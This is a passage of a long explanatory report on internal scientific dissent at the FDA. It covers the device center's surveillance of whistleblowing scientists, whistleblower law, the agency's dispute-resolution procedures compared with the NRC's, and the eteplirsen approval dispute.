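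Later studies of patients have not settled the matter. Several failed to reproduce the benefit reported in PLATO. In one AstraZeneca-funded trial, mostly in Japanese patients, 9.0% of those on ticagrelor had an event counted in the main outcome, against 6.3% on clopidogrel. Eric Bates, a cardiologist who helped write the American treatment guidelines, wants the guidelines reconsidered but sees no reason to challenge PLATO. He thinks better stents and preventive care have since left less for ticagrelor to improve. Uppsala University's *Natural experimental evidence supports the real-world effectiveness of ticagrelor* (2025) describes a reply to The BMJ by two Swedish researchers, who argue that the drug works in ordinary practice.

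None of these studies can show whether PLATO's adjudicators counted heart attacks correctly in 2009. A blinded re-adjudication by outsiders, like the one the FDA ordered for RECORD, would be a much better test. AstraZeneca could also publish the comparison between its own sites and the contractors' sites without running another trial.

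## Medical device scientists: monitoring, retaliation and whistleblower law

Marciniak made his case in reviews and memos that the FDA published. Nine scientists in the agency's device center, CDRH, complained internally without success, so they wrote to Congress in October 2008 and to President-elect Obama's transition team in January 2009. In 2010 the center began secretly recording what five of its scientists did on their computers. Within eighteen months, four of the five had lost their jobs.

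### The devices in dispute

Most devices that CDRH reviews reach the market by a short route called 510(k), in which the company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The full review, for the riskiest devices, requires much more evidence. In 2007, 41 devices went through the full review and 3,052 took a shorter route, according to *In F.D.A. Files, Claims of Leniency* (Gardiner Harris, 2009).

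The scientists told Congress that managers had "corrupted and interfered with the scientific review of medical devices", and the House Energy and Commerce Committee quoted those words when it announced an investigation. They said managers had ordered them to change their reviews and to accept weak methods because the FDA had accepted those methods before. Their disagreement was partly with the law, because comparing new devices with old ones encourages arguments from precedent. A manager could agree that nobody had shown a device to be useful and still find it equivalent to one on the market.

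Their main example was iCAD's SecondLook, software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. The reviewers objected that iCAD had never tested it with radiologists, the people who would use it. They feared it would miss cancers and that its false marks would lead to needless biopsies. Nakashima and Rein report in *Staffers sue FDA over monitoring personal email* that the review team recommended against approval three times and middle managers agreed each time, but a senior manager approved the device in 2008. The approval followed a phone call from Christopher Shays, a congressman whose district included the US base of Fujifilm, which made the screening equipment. Shays said he had asked only for a decision. iCAD's chief executive said the company had done all the appropriate testing.

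The second big dispute was over General Electric's application to market a CT scanner for colon cancer screening. Robert Smith, a medical officer and former radiology professor, and Julian Nicholas, a physician working for CDRH, did not want to expose healthy people to the radiation when an ordinary colonoscopy would do. Nicholas estimated that CT scans cause 1.5% to 2% of cancers, according to Perrone (2010), in *Scientist*. That estimate covered all CT scans, so it is weak evidence of the risk from one low-dose scan in an older person. Supporters of the procedure argued that the benefit of finding polyps in such patients far outweighed the risk.

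The scientists also objected to an ultrasound labor monitor that could malfunction, a device that might wrongly diagnose osteoporosis, and AngioCt, which combined CT images with X-rays to guide heart surgeons. An FDA cardiologist warned that misleading images from AngioCt could cause a surgeon to puncture an artery. He wanted a clinical trial, but a supervisor who had met with the company pressed for the shorter review.

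Later evidence supports some of these objections better than others. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues compared several hundred thousand mammograms and found that radiologists were no more accurate with computer-aided detection than without it. That supports the iCAD reviewers, although the study was about this type of software in general. CT screening for colon cancer has become more accepted, and Medicare began paying for it in 2025 after refusing to in 2010. This does not settle whether the label should have carried the radiation warning Nicholas requested in 2009.

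The FDA answered that scientists often disagree about safety and effectiveness, and that its policies bar managers from penalizing staff for their scientific views. It added that the inspector general of its parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), had looked into the claims of retaliation and taken no further action. Nicholas said the inspector general's office had never contacted him. He had taken his concerns to Jeffrey Shuren, the center's director, in September 2009, and lost his post a month later.

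### From a leak to surveillance

In January 2009 The New York Times quoted an internal FDA memo about the iCAD device, and iCAD complained the same day. That October a Wall Street Journal reporter read aloud from another internal review during a call with CDRH staff. To find the source of the leaks, the center checked who had opened the relevant files. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Food and Drug Administration's Computer Monitoring of Certain Employees* (2014), Smith was the only person to open them without a valid reason.

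In March 2010 the Times described General Electric's application and quoted Smith and Nicholas. The company's lawyers demanded an investigation in a letter that reached Ruth McKee, the center's executive officer, on April 21. By the next day, a contractor had installed monitoring software on Smith's laptop. The inspector general found no sign that officials had considered any other response or consulted the agency's lawyers first.

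The program, Spector, took a screenshot every five seconds and logged every keystroke, including passwords. The inspector general found no evidence that anyone read the keystroke logs. A second program copied the scientists' hard drives and the personal thumb drives they plugged in. It also recovered files that the owner of one thumb drive had deleted.

McKee gave the contractor a short list of search terms, including "colonography" and the letter K followed by numbers, which is how the FDA labels 510(k) applications. The list also named colleagues whose reports managers suspected Smith of ghostwriting. The contractor used these terms only to pick out relevant screenshots after the Spector software had captured them. The software could not exclude messages to lawyers or senators, and nobody told the contractor to discard them.

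The FDA therefore collected e-mails to congressional staff, messages to the scientists' own lawyers, and drafts of complaints to the Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that investigates retaliation against whistleblowers. In June 2010 the contractor summarized the results in a report that sorted people into "primary", "secondary" and "ancillary" subjects and "media outlets". The surveillance files listed 21 people, including Representative Chris Van Hollen, according to Truthout's *In Vast Effort, FDA Spied on Emails of Its Own Scientists*, a reprint of a New York Times article.

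Officials soon extended the monitoring to four more scientists, and it lasted until 2011. Nakashima and Rein dated the first interception to January 2009 because the FDA's files included an e-mail from that month. In it, Paul Hardy, a device reviewer, asked a congressional aide whether it was a crime to report misconduct to Congress. The inspector general dated the start of monitoring to April 2010. The accounts are compatible if the FDA captured the e-mail after monitoring began.

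### Was the monitoring justified?

The FDA said it was protecting trade secrets. Companies give it designs and unpublished results that competitors would like to see, and the law requires it to keep them confidential. In testimony to the House, the FDA's chief operating officer, Walter Harris (2014), cited an employee named Liang who had traded drug company shares for years using information from an agency database. FDA officials also said they had never intended to interfere with the scientists' contacts with Congress.

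The inspector general accepted that the center had good reason to suspect a leak. Employees saw a notice at every login that they had no right of privacy on the system. He found no evidence that officials had set out to capture messages to Congress, but he faulted them for starting such intrusive monitoring without first asking lawyers whether it complied with the Constitution, wiretapping law and whistleblower law. He left the question of legality to the courts, where the scientists had sued.

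Congressional investigators went further in a joint staff report, House Oversight Committee and Senate Judiciary Committee's *Limitless Surveillance at the FDA* (2014), which concluded that the monitoring was unlawful to the extent it covered communications with Congress and the Office of Special Counsel. The investigators had a stake, since the FDA had captured e-mails from a former aide to Senator Grassley, one of the report's two sponsors. House Democrats defended the FDA and pointed to the inspector general's findings, according to AP's *Republicans blast FDA monitoring of whistleblowers* (2014).

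The investigators collected damaging testimony, whatever their motives. McKee said she had thought monitoring was "fair game". When asked why he had not narrowed the monitoring after it picked up messages to Congress, Shuren said "it just didn't dawn on me".

The method also did not suit the purpose, because officials wanted to know who had already leaked documents but recorded what the scientists did next. McKee said she had understood that a search of past activity was technically impossible. One of the contractor's investigators testified that he could have searched old e-mails on the FDA's servers and did not know why nobody had asked him to. Such a search might have found nothing, because private webmail leaves few traces, but it would have been a far less intrusive first step.

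The FDA never found out who had given the documents to the newspapers, but it did find that scientists had e-mailed confidential information to a former colleague. In 2011 it sent letters to several companies apologizing for an unauthorized disclosure. The Justice Department declined to prosecute anyone. In May 2012, a contractor hired to print the surveillance records put about 80,000 pages of them on a public website, including hundreds of confidential documents about devices. The surveillance was meant to protect company secrets, but this release probably exposed more of them than the original leak did.

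### Retaliation or management?

The center put Smith on leave in July 2010 and let his appointment expire at the end of the month. It did not renew a second scientist's appointment that November, and in December it told a third that it would remove her for releasing agency information. She returned on a temporary appointment in 2012. Hardy lost his post in October 2011. The fifth scientist still worked at CDRH in 2014.

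The timing looks bad for the managers. They knew from intercepted e-mails that some of the scientists were preparing a complaint to the Office of Special Counsel, and Smith was no longer at the FDA when the group filed it. Hardy's case looks worse for them, because McKee testified that the only disclosures the monitoring had found on Hardy's computer were to Congress.

Shuren gave a different explanation for Smith's departure. He described a "toxic" office in which Smith and his allies intimidated colleagues and delayed reviews, for example by refusing to attend meetings until managers showed them every e-mail they had exchanged with a company. He said managers had wanted to let Smith's contract lapse two years earlier, but the commissioner's office had made them renew it. Managers therefore wanted him gone before the surveillance began, but his complaints could still have been a reason,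 because the scientists had begun complaining in 2007.

Neither investigation tried to establish whether the devices were dangerous. The Office of Special Counsel did find in May 2012 that the scientists' claims were strong enough to require a full investigation, a conclusion that requires less evidence than finding them correct.

In June 2012 the White House budget office warned all agencies not to let monitoring discourage whistleblowers. The FDA's interim policy of September 2013 requires a senior official's written authorization, legal review and a narrow scope for monitoring. The inspector general thought this met his recommendations. The House Oversight Committee and Senate Judiciary Committee staff objected that managers could still read protected messages. They were right to see this as the main weakness, because senior officials had also approved the 2010 monitoring. A filter run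 by someone outside the dissenter's chain of command would protect dissenters better than requiring another official's approval.

### What whistleblower law protects

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 forbids federal managers to punish employees for disclosing certain kinds of wrongdoing or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". An employee who reasonably believes the information shows such wrongdoing or danger is protected even if mistaken. The act does not specify who must receive the disclosure, so it can cover talking to a journalist. A separate provision protects the right to give information to Congress. The inspector general interpreted the act's definition of punishment to include singling out an employee for surveillance.

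The act does not automatically protect scientific disagreement. Under amendments that Congress passed in 2012, it excludes complaints about a manager's lawful policy decisions unless the employee reasonably believes that the decision reveals one of the listed wrongs or dangers. A reviewer who thinks a device could hide tumors has a good claim to protection, and a stronger one than a reviewer who thinks a device is useless but harmless.

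The 2012 amendments also protect employees who reveal the censorship of research, which they define as any effort to distort, misrepresent or suppress research, analysis or technical information. The employee must reasonably believe that the censorship is illegal or will cause serious harm, such as a danger to the public. An order to rewrite a safety review, which is what the CDRH scientists alleged, could fit this definition.

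To win a retaliation case, an employee must show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, and close timing can be enough. The agency must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. In a case like Smith's, the main dispute would be over the older complaints about his conduct.

### The trade-secret limit

The Whistleblower Protection Act does not protect public disclosures that the law specifically prohibits. This exception matters more at the FDA than at most agencies because the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act makes it a crime for an employee to reveal a company's trade secrets. That prohibition covers disclosures to the press but not to Congress. A broader criminal statute also covers confidential business information, and an employee who violates it can be fired as well as prosecuted.

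FDA regulations go further, and sometimes forbid staff even to reveal that an application exists. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that whistleblowers can lose the protection of the Whistleblower Protection Act if a statute prohibits their disclosure, but not if only a regulation does. A scientist who wanted to disclose an internal review would still need a lawyer to work out which pages a statute protects.

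Nicholas stayed within this limit in March 2010, when he described the dangers of CT screening at a public hearing but refused to name the manufacturer or discuss its application. When a reviewer withholds such details, outsiders cannot check the claim against the data. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, Shuren believed that employees could give confidential information to the press if the FDA was ignoring an urgent danger. The trade-secret provision contains no such exception, so a reviewer who needs to show someone the sponsor's data is much safer taking it to Congress.

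### Job protections since 2025

An employee who suffers retaliation normally complains to the Office of Special Counsel and can then appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which can order reinstatement. Both bodies have become less independent of the president. In February 2025 President Trump fired the special counsel, Hampton Dellinger, although the law allowed removal only for cause. Dellinger dropped his legal challenge in March, after an appeals court let the firing take effect. Trump also fired a member of the board, which then lacked a quorum from the spring until October. Its administrative judges kept hearing cases, but the board could not rule on appeals from their decisions.

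A rule that the government's personnel office issued in February 2026 may matter more in the long run. It creates a category of career jobs, called Schedule Policy/Career, for people who influence policy, and the president decides which jobs go into it. People in these jobs can no longer appeal a dismissal to the board. The Whistleblower Protection Act excludes policy-making positions of this kind, so a dissenter in one must rely on the agency to enforce the ban on retaliation, even though its leaders may be the people who want to fire the dissenter.

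Reviewers who only make recommendations are less obvious candidates for the new category than the division and office directors who sign decisions. But a reviewer's finding often depends on a director willing to defend it against an appointed superior, and a director who can be fired without appeal has more reason to give way.

Newer and temporary staff had weak protection even before these changes. The center could remove Smith by letting his appointment run out. In February 2025 the FDA dismissed many employees who were still on probation, including device reviewers, and within days asked some of them to come back.

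## The FDA's formal procedures for internal disagreement, 1996–2025

Whistleblower law can protect a reviewer from punishment, but it does not oblige anyone at the FDA to reconsider a decision. Reviewers who want a decision reconsidered depend on the agency's own procedures, which rest on two federal regulations. One requires the administrative file on a decision to include the recommendations of the individual employees who worked on it, and to show any significant disagreement and how it ended. The other lets an employee ask a supervisor to review a decision, as Shapiro and Ritsick explain in *A Difference of Opinion* (2012), a law blog post. The FDA's centers have added their own rules about who hears such a request and how fast.

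### The 1996 policy: a signed review stays as written

Under FDA's *Resolution of Disputes* (1996), a CDER policy, a review was the reviewer's own work. A supervisor could comment on drafts but could not order changes. A supervisor who still disagreed had to explain why in a separate memo for the file and send the reviewer a copy. The division director then met with both of them if either asked, settled the matter and added another memo. The dispute could continue to the office director and finally to a deputy center director. Once the reviewer had signed the final version, nobody could alter or remove it, and even the reviewer could only add a memo.

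This protected the written record well, and it probably helps explain why so many dissenting reviews survive. But early drafts were not part of the file, and staff could throw them away. A manager who talked a reviewer out of a conclusion before the reviewer signed might leave no record of it. When managers pressed Graham to soften his conclusion about Vioxx, for example, they were objecting to a draft poster.

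The policy also covered only disagreements over a single application as they moved up a single chain of command. A safety reviewer in another office had no way to make the approval division respond to a memo, however good it was.

### The pilot that nobody used

The FDA announced its pilot for differing professional opinions shortly before Graham's testimony. The pilot began in CDER on November 4, 2004, and was to last a year. The FDA's *Documenting Differing Professional Opinions and Dispute Resolution* (2004) limited its use to actions, or failures to act, that could seriously harm public health.

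The employee sent a written statement to CDER's ombudsman, an official who hears disputes outside the chain of command. The statement had to describe the position in dispute, the employee's view, the kind of disagreement and the possible harm to the public. It also had to name at least three FDA employees who could serve on a review panel. The ombudsman consulted the center director and decided within five business days whether the matter was serious enough for a panel. If so, the center director appointed a chair, usually an office director, who added two or three members, one of them from the employee's list. The panel had 30 calendar days to advise the center director, who decided within another five business days.

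The Pink Sheet headline *CDER Dispute Resolution Policy Will Test “Ad Hoc” Arbitration* slightly overstated the panel's authority. An arbitrator's ruling normally binds both sides, but this panel could only make a recommendation.

According to GAO, nobody had used the pilot by February 2006. The FDA had also set up a Drug Safety Oversight Board, partly to settle disputes between the approval and safety offices, but the board had not handled any such disputes. GAO's *Postmarket Drug Safety* reports that CDER had not resolved any disagreements through the procedure by July 2009. The main disputes over Ketek and Avandia took place during those years. Ross and his colleagues apparently did not file their written warnings about Ketek as a differing professional opinion.

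The ombudsman told GAO that the office had managed disputes well enough to keep them from reaching the formal stage, but the answers GAO got from 52 employees of the approval and safety offices suggest otherwise. Thirteen of them had disagreed with an FDA action, or failure to act, that they thought could significantly harm public health. When GAO asked why they had not filed, allowing more than one reason, seven said they preferred to record their opinion in writing, six had not known about the procedure, and three doubted its fairness. None said they had preferred to talk to the ombudsman informally, though one would expect that answer if the ombudsman's explanation were right.

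In 2007, CDER asked staff why nobody was using the procedure. Few replied, and CDER concluded that staff did not feel strongly about the matter. That conclusion suited CDER, but people who distrust a procedure may also not bother to answer questions about it. The seven who preferred to write memos had a sensible reason, since an ordinary memo goes into the file without anyone's permission.

The doubts about fairness had some basis too. The center director helped decide which disputes to hear, chose the panel's chair and made the final decision. GAO recommended in 2006 that the FDA make the process more independent. An official replied that the ombudsman needed the director's scientific expertise, but conceded that the ombudsman did not meet the standards of independence set by a coalition of federal ombudsmen. In 2009 GAO concluded that the FDA's planned changes would not solve the problem,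 but it lists the recommendation as "Closed – Implemented".

### The agency-wide guide of 2009

The FDA (2009) now requires every center to have a written procedure for scientific disputes, under a guide it issued in January 2009 and last changed in 2021. The procedure must set time limits, offer a faster route to the center director for urgent cases and promise protection from retaliation. The guide's introduction cites Commissioner von Eschenbach on the importance of valuing differences of opinion, although Ross had heard him express a different attitude toward dissent at the Ketek meeting in 2006.

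Under the guide, staff normally keep working on an application during a dispute, and the FDA may make its decision before the appeal is over. The center director can delay the decision only after finding both that the dispute raises substantial questions about a significant risk to public health and that waiting would not harm the public. The second condition will often be hard to meet when the drug treats a serious disease. If the drug is already on sale, patients keep taking it during the appeal.

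An employee has ten days to appeal a center director's unfavorable decision to the commissioner's office. A board chaired by the FDA's chief scientist reviews the appeal. The board includes the centers' ombudsmen, and members from the center in dispute recuse themselves. The board has 60 days to complete its review, and the commissioner must decide by day 90.

This appeal examines the process, not the science. The board asks whether the center followed its procedures, whether it considered all the relevant evidence, and whether the employee had a chance to be heard at each level. If any of these did not happen, the commissioner can return the case to the same center director for another decision.

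The question about relevant evidence leaves some room for scientific judgment, because a board can hardly tell whether a center ignored an important study without reading it. Under one sentence in the guide, the commissioner makes a final decision "about the issue under dispute", but the detailed instructions are narrower. A 2016 appeal over eteplirsen, a drug for muscular dystrophy, tested this limit.

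There is a good argument for the limit. The commissioner is a political appointee, and the board's members may know little about the disease in question. If they could re-decide the scientific questions, any dispute that reached them would let an appointee overrule the center's experts. But the limit also means that nobody above the center director has a duty to check whether the director was right.

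### Equal Voice and alignment

CDER was already using Equal Voice in 2009 for disagreements between disciplines, which the 1996 policy had largely left out. It issued a formal policy in September 2010. Pink Sheet summed up the guidelines as giving each discipline equal time but not equal weight. That summary is still fair, because a decision-maker must hear every relevant discipline but may give more weight to those whose expertise matters most to the question.

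The safety staff had noticed some improvement by 2009. Several told GAO that the approval office now consistently answered their recommendations, even if it did not always follow them. Of the 52 employees, 39 thought the safety office had gained influence since 2006. Of the 22 from the approval office, 14 considered the safety office an equal partner, but 17 of the 30 from the safety office thought the approval office's view still counted for more.

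In 2022 CDER rewrote Equal Voice and merged the later versions of the 1996 policy and the 2004 pilot into it. CDER revised the text again in August 2025. According to the change log, it did so to comply with Executive Order 14151, President Trump's order against diversity, equity and inclusion programs. The log lists no change to the appeals.

Under the FDA's current procedure, the decision-maker collects each discipline's views, shares the planned decision with staff and explains how each view affected it. The decision is final if the others align, which means they agree to support it on the understanding that the decision-maker considered every perspective and relied on evidence. They can align even if they disagree with the result.

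The FDA could not function if every decision needed unanimous agreement, so a concept like alignment is useful. But it makes the record harder to interpret. If a memo records only that a team of five reached alignment, a reader cannot tell whether all five agreed or three of them supported the decision despite disagreeing. Alignment also limits appeals. The formal procedures are for staff who cannot align, so a reviewer who agrees to support a decision has little basis for appealing it afterward, although the reviewer's written opinion stays in the file.

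The representatives of each discipline must also check with their own managers that their position fits the discipline's policies. In the dispute over Arava, the safety reviewers' division director supported their call for withdrawal, according to GAO, but the head of the safety office disagreed. Under Equal Voice, the safety office might well have entered the discussion opposed to its own reviewers, who would have had to appeal within their office first.

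Their managers had reasons for disagreeing. A panel of senior CDER staff had examined 16 cases of liver failure, and most members thought Arava was the likely cause in only two. Outside consultants found possible cases but no definite ones.

The 1996 rule forbade supervisors to order changes to reviews. Equal Voice does not repeat that ban. Instead, it says less precisely that staff must not be "pressured to change their viewpoints if alignment cannot be achieved". This covers more than direct orders, but it is harder to enforce because pressure is harder to prove than an order.

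### What a dispute statement may contain

A formal appeal begins with a dispute statement, in which one or more employees explain what they disagree with, what they want changed and why. They must sign and date it, list the recipients and put it in the administrative file. Nobody may alter or remove it after that.

The statement must keep to factual, regulatory and policy issues, and may not include defamatory remarks, undocumented charges or personnel complaints. Marciniak's attack on Duke's reputation would probably have broken this rule. The rule keeps the argument on the evidence, but a reviewer who suspects a manager of favoring a company has to raise that suspicion elsewhere, such as with the inspector general.

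Dissenters must also confirm that the original decision-maker had a chance to review everything they rely on, and must take any new information back to that person. CDER counts a new analysis of old data as new information, so a reviewer can be in the awkward position of having to take a reanalysis back to the person whose decision they dispute.

Suppose a division director dismisses a reviewer's finding of extra heart attacks because a few very old patients might account for it. The reviewer repeats the calculation without those patients and finds the same risk. This responds directly to the director's objection, but the reviewer cannot simply add it to an appeal to the office director. The reviewer has to submit the new analysis to the division director, and work on the application continues in the meantime.

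A federal regulation requires appeals to rest on information already in the file. This is reasonable, because a new calculation might persuade the division director and make the appeal unnecessary. Without the rule, either side could also surprise the other with new numbers at every level. But the regulation refers to new information, and CDER chose to count reanalysis as new information. Since reanalysis is much of what FDA reviewers do, this restricts their use of the kind of evidence they are most likely to have. A reviewer who expects a dispute should run the likely counter-analyses before the manager decides.

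### Procedures A, B and C

Procedure A covers disagreements within one chain of command. The dispute statement goes to the official one level above the person making the decision. That official considers the arguments, decides, and explains the decision in a memo. An employee who still disagrees may repeat the process at each higher level up to the center director, and then turn to the commissioner's office.

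Procedure B covers disagreements between disciplines. It works the same way, except that the official hearing the appeal should consult managers of equal rank in the other disciplines. One person still decides, so the safety office can give its view but has no vote. Equal Voice sets no deadlines for either procedure and only recommends prompt action.

In all three procedures, the official who decides the appeal should also take over authority to sign the regulatory decision. If an office director accepts a reviewer's appeal, the division director does not have to sign a decision he or she opposed. An office director who rejects the appeal has to take personal responsibility for the approval or the label.

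Under Procedure C, which developed from the 2004 pilot, an employee can take an urgent dispute directly to the center director. The employee must believe that the decision would significantly harm the FDA's mission to protect public health and that Procedure A or B would probably take too long. A footnote defines such harm fairly broadly, and it can include a decision that goes against the data or existing precedent without adequate justification.

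The employee sends the ombudsman a dispute statement, an account of the likely harm, and a reason for skipping the other procedures. The employee may also suggest at least three FDA staff for the panel, and the chair should choose one of them. If time permits, the chair can add another expert from inside or outside the agency. The maximum timetable is as follows.

| Step | Who acts | Business days allowed | Running total |
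|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or refuse the appeal | Ombudsman, in consultation with the center director | 5 | 5 |
| Appoint the panel | Center director names a chair, who names the members | 5 | 10 |
| Review the dispute and make a recommendation | Panel | 35 | 45 |
| Decide | Center director | 5 | 50 |

An appeal can take fifty business days, or ten weeks, and longer if an outside panelist must be screened for conflicts of interest. The FDA's 2005 timetable left about two months between the finished reviews and the target date for a standard decision, so an appeal filed when the reviews were complete could end more than a week after the target. For a priority drug, with about one month between those dates, it could end almost six weeks late. The center director may either let the FDA miss its target or give the panel less time. A further appeal to the commissioner's office could add another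 100 calendar days, including the ten allowed for filing.

The center director is involved in nearly every stage of an appeal: the director advises the ombudsman on whether to accept it, appoints the panel's chair, can shorten the panel's review and can reject its recommendation. GAO's criticism from 2006 and 2009 therefore still applies to the 2025 text.

Nobody can use Procedure C once the center director has decided the matter. Janet Woodcock, for example, personally settled the disputes over rosiglitazone in 2007 and 2010. Under the current rules, neither side could have used C afterward, and A and B would have returned the dispute to her, leaving only the appeal about process. The procedures can help a reviewer whose division director is wrong and whose center director is willing to listen, but they offer little to a reviewer who disagrees with the center director.

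Filing under C is also conspicuous, because everyone in the employee's management chain receives written notice whether the ombudsman accepts or refuses the case. After a refusal, the employee can still use A or B, or appeal the refusal to the commissioner's office within ten days. CDER promises to protect staff from retaliation for disagreeing, but it offers no way to file confidentially.

The resulting documents stay inside the agency unless the FDA chooses or is required to release them. The people involved get copies of the decision, and the records go into the administrative file. Equal Voice gives the author no way to request publication and does not require CDER to report how many appeals it receives.

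A separate guide from the FDA (2014) applies when two centers disagree, for instance about a drug and the diagnostic test that doctors would use with it. Staff can take the dispute up through both centers, but only the center directors can take it to the commissioner.

### The device center's procedure

Shuren approved CDRH's first procedure on October 30, 2009, the same month Nicholas lost his post. The current version, FDA's *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP) for Resolution of Internal Differences of Opinion*, has been in force since May 2024. A reviewer has ten days to send the ombudsman a memo, and the ombudsman has ten days to decide whether the dispute qualifies. If it does, the next manager up should generally rule on it within 45 days.

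Each further appeal follows the same steps. A dispute that went through a division director, an office director and the center director could take 195 days (3 × (10 + 10 + 45)), and longer if a manager called in outside experts. As in CDER, the regulatory decision normally goes ahead in the meantime. Managers can appeal too. If a division director sides with a reviewer over a branch chief, the chief can take the case to the office director.

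On paper, CDRH's ombudsman is more independent than CDER's, because he or she does not have to consult the center director about which ordinary disputes to accept. But CDRH does not provide for a review panel. A reviewer can ask for outside expertise, though the manager hearing the dispute can refuse.

The HHS inspector general's *Scientific Disagreements Regarding Medical Device Regulatory Decisions* provides a rare count of disputes. Investigators asked CDRH reviewers and managers to identify disagreements from fiscal years 2008 to 2010, and examined the files on the 36 they reported. Three occurred after October 2009, and staff used the new procedure to resolve them. Most of the 36 resolutions did not lead directly to a device's approval or clearance.

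The drop to three might mean that managers had begun to resolve disagreements earlier, or that reviewers had become more cautious. Some staff had concerns about expressing differences of opinion, and not everyone had received training on the new procedure. The count depended on what people chose to report, so it is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

Nobody appears to have published a count for CDER since GAO's in 2009. At least one later dispute, over eteplirsen, reached the commissioner, but there are no figures on how many appeals staff have filed under Equal Voice or how many they have won.

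### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's program

The FDA evidently borrowed from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees the safety of US nuclear power plants. The NRC inspector general's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* describes a policy of encouraging employees to "make known their best professional judgements" even when these differ from the prevailing view. CDER's 2004 pilot and CDRH's current procedure both repeat that wording almost word for word.

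NRC staff can file a non-concurrence against a draft, or a differing professional opinion against a position the agency has already taken. The table compares CDER's Procedure C with the differing professional opinion program described in an NRC directive (2023).

| | CDER's Procedure C | NRC's program in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who screens the case | Ombudsman, with the center director | Program manager, with the director of the enforcement office |
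| Panel | One member from the employee's list, if there is one | The same, and members should have no authority over the employee |
| Who decides | Center director | Usually the head of the office that took the disputed position |
| Further appeal | On process | On technical merits |
| Confidential filing | No provision | A manager can file on the employee's behalf |
| Publication | No provision | The employee can ask managers to consider it |
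| Target time | 50 business days | 135 business days, plus 77 for an appeal |

The NRC's program is better for the dissenter in most of these respects, particularly the appeal. An employee can appeal to the agency's executive director or, in some cases, the commissioners by pointing out technical errors in the decision. The panel must agree with the employee on a summary of the issues before it starts, which makes it harder for the panel to answer a weaker version of the complaint. The panel is not allowed to consider the employee's motives.

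The program is not fully independent, because the head of the office whose position is in dispute usually makes the first decision. Some dissents also stay out of public view. In a paper on reactor inspections, NRC staff told the commissioners about a non-concurrence but attached it as a non-public document. The NRC does publish how many non-concurrences and differing professional opinions its staff file each year.

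In March 2026 the NRC shortened its deadlines, partly in response to a presidential order for faster licensing. It now aims to resolve a differing professional opinion in 11 to 21 business days instead of 135. It will rank cases by their importance for safety and free the assigned staff from other work. Staff use the two procedures at most about ten times a year, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026).

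Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, said that many of the disputes were not very important for safety and that the reviews would be just as thorough. Resolving disputes faster would also help dissenters, since a finding is less useful if it arrives after the agency has acted. But the 2023 directive allowed 75 business days for the panel stage alone. The NRC tried the new process on two non-concurrences, which took an average of 7.5 business days. King did not mention a trial on a differing professional opinion, the kind of case that normally needs a panel.

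## Eteplirsen and Elevidys: center directors who approved against their reviewers, 2016–2025

The NRC lets its staff appeal a decision on technical grounds, but the FDA's final stage of internal appeal covers only process. Ellis Unger, who directed the CDER office responsible for neurology drugs, tested that limit in 2016 when he appealed center director Janet Woodcock's decision to approve eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. His staff objected mainly that the sponsor, Sarepta Therapeutics, had not shown that the drug worked.

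In 2023 and 2024 Peter Marks, the director of CBER, also overruled his reviewers on Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy for the same disease. Both directors were career officials, and they argued that boys with a fatal disease could not wait for better evidence.

### Twelve boys and a trace of dystrophin

Duchenne muscular dystrophy affects about 1 in 3,600 boys. A mutation leaves their muscle cells with almost no dystrophin, a protein that cushions the cells as they contract. The boys gradually lose the ability to walk, and most die of heart or lung failure between their teens and their thirties. Eteplirsen makes cells skip exon 51, one section of the faulty genetic instructions, so that they can read the rest and make a shortened dystrophin. People with Becker muscular dystrophy, a milder disease, have a similar shortened protein. The drug suits the mutations of about 13% of Duchenne patients.

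Sarepta based its application for eteplirsen mainly on a trial in 12 boys. For the first 24 weeks, four took a lower dose, four a higher dose and four a placebo, and then all 12 took the drug. At 24 weeks, the treated boys had done no better than the placebo group on the trial's main measure, how far they could walk in six minutes. Once all 12 were on the drug, researchers could compare them only with patients outside the trial. The FDA's reviewers concluded that after about three and a half years the boys were declining much as untreated boys do.

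Sarepta could still seek accelerated approval if it showed a rise in dystrophin that was reasonably likely to predict a benefit. In a 2013 paper on the trial, researchers reported a large rise. They had stained slices of muscle and counted the fibers that contained dystrophin. This method can mislead because a fiber counts as positive however little dystrophin it contains. If every fiber had 1% of the normal amount, the count would be 100%. Another method, the Western blot, measures how much of the protein is in a sample.

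Unger (2016), in *Agency Scientific Dispute*, traced how the estimates shrank as the methods improved.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Stained fibers, Sarepta's first analysis | 50% to 60% positive |
| The same images, read by three pathologists who did not know the treatment | A small increase at the lower dose, none at the higher dose |
| Stained fibers at week 180, with a new staining method | 17.4% positive, against 1.1% in untreated samples |
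| Western blot at week 180 | 0.93% of the normal amount of dystrophin |
| Western blot in a second study, at week 48 | An increase of 0.22% to 0.32% of the normal amount |

The week 180 results were hard to interpret because little tissue was left from the muscle samples taken before treatment, so researchers had to use samples from other boys for most of the comparison. The second study, Study 301, was better because Sarepta took samples from the same muscle before and after treatment, and FDA staff watched the laboratory work. The average increase among 12 boys was statistically significant, but eight of them gained 0.25% or less. One boy gained 1.3%, which accounts for between a third and a half of the average increase.

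### Was it reasonably likely to help?

Woodcock and Unger agreed that Study 301 had shown an increase in dystrophin, and that nobody knew how much a boy needed to benefit. Unger cited experts who had proposed about 10% of the normal amount as the minimum for a measurable benefit. Woodcock thought this threshold came from staining studies, which gave figures about ten percentage points higher than Western blots did in such patients. The true threshold might therefore be far lower, or there might be no threshold at all.

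Woodcock's best evidence came from boys with a different mutation, whose cells can sometimes make traces of dystrophin without treatment. Two groups of researchers had found that these boys kept walking about two years longer than other boys with Duchenne. Unger agreed that even six more months of walking would matter a great deal to a boy and his family.

Unger replied that laboratories measured such tiny amounts too differently for anyone to compare Sarepta's results with older studies. Sarepta's own interim chief executive had warned the FDA's advisory committee against that comparison. Even if the comparison was valid, Unger argued, an increase of 0.3% was far too small. He compared the effect to clearing a thirty-second of an inch from ten inches of snow. Dystrophin supports the muscle cell physically, so a trace of it should not do much, unlike a trace of an enzyme, which can work over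 and over.

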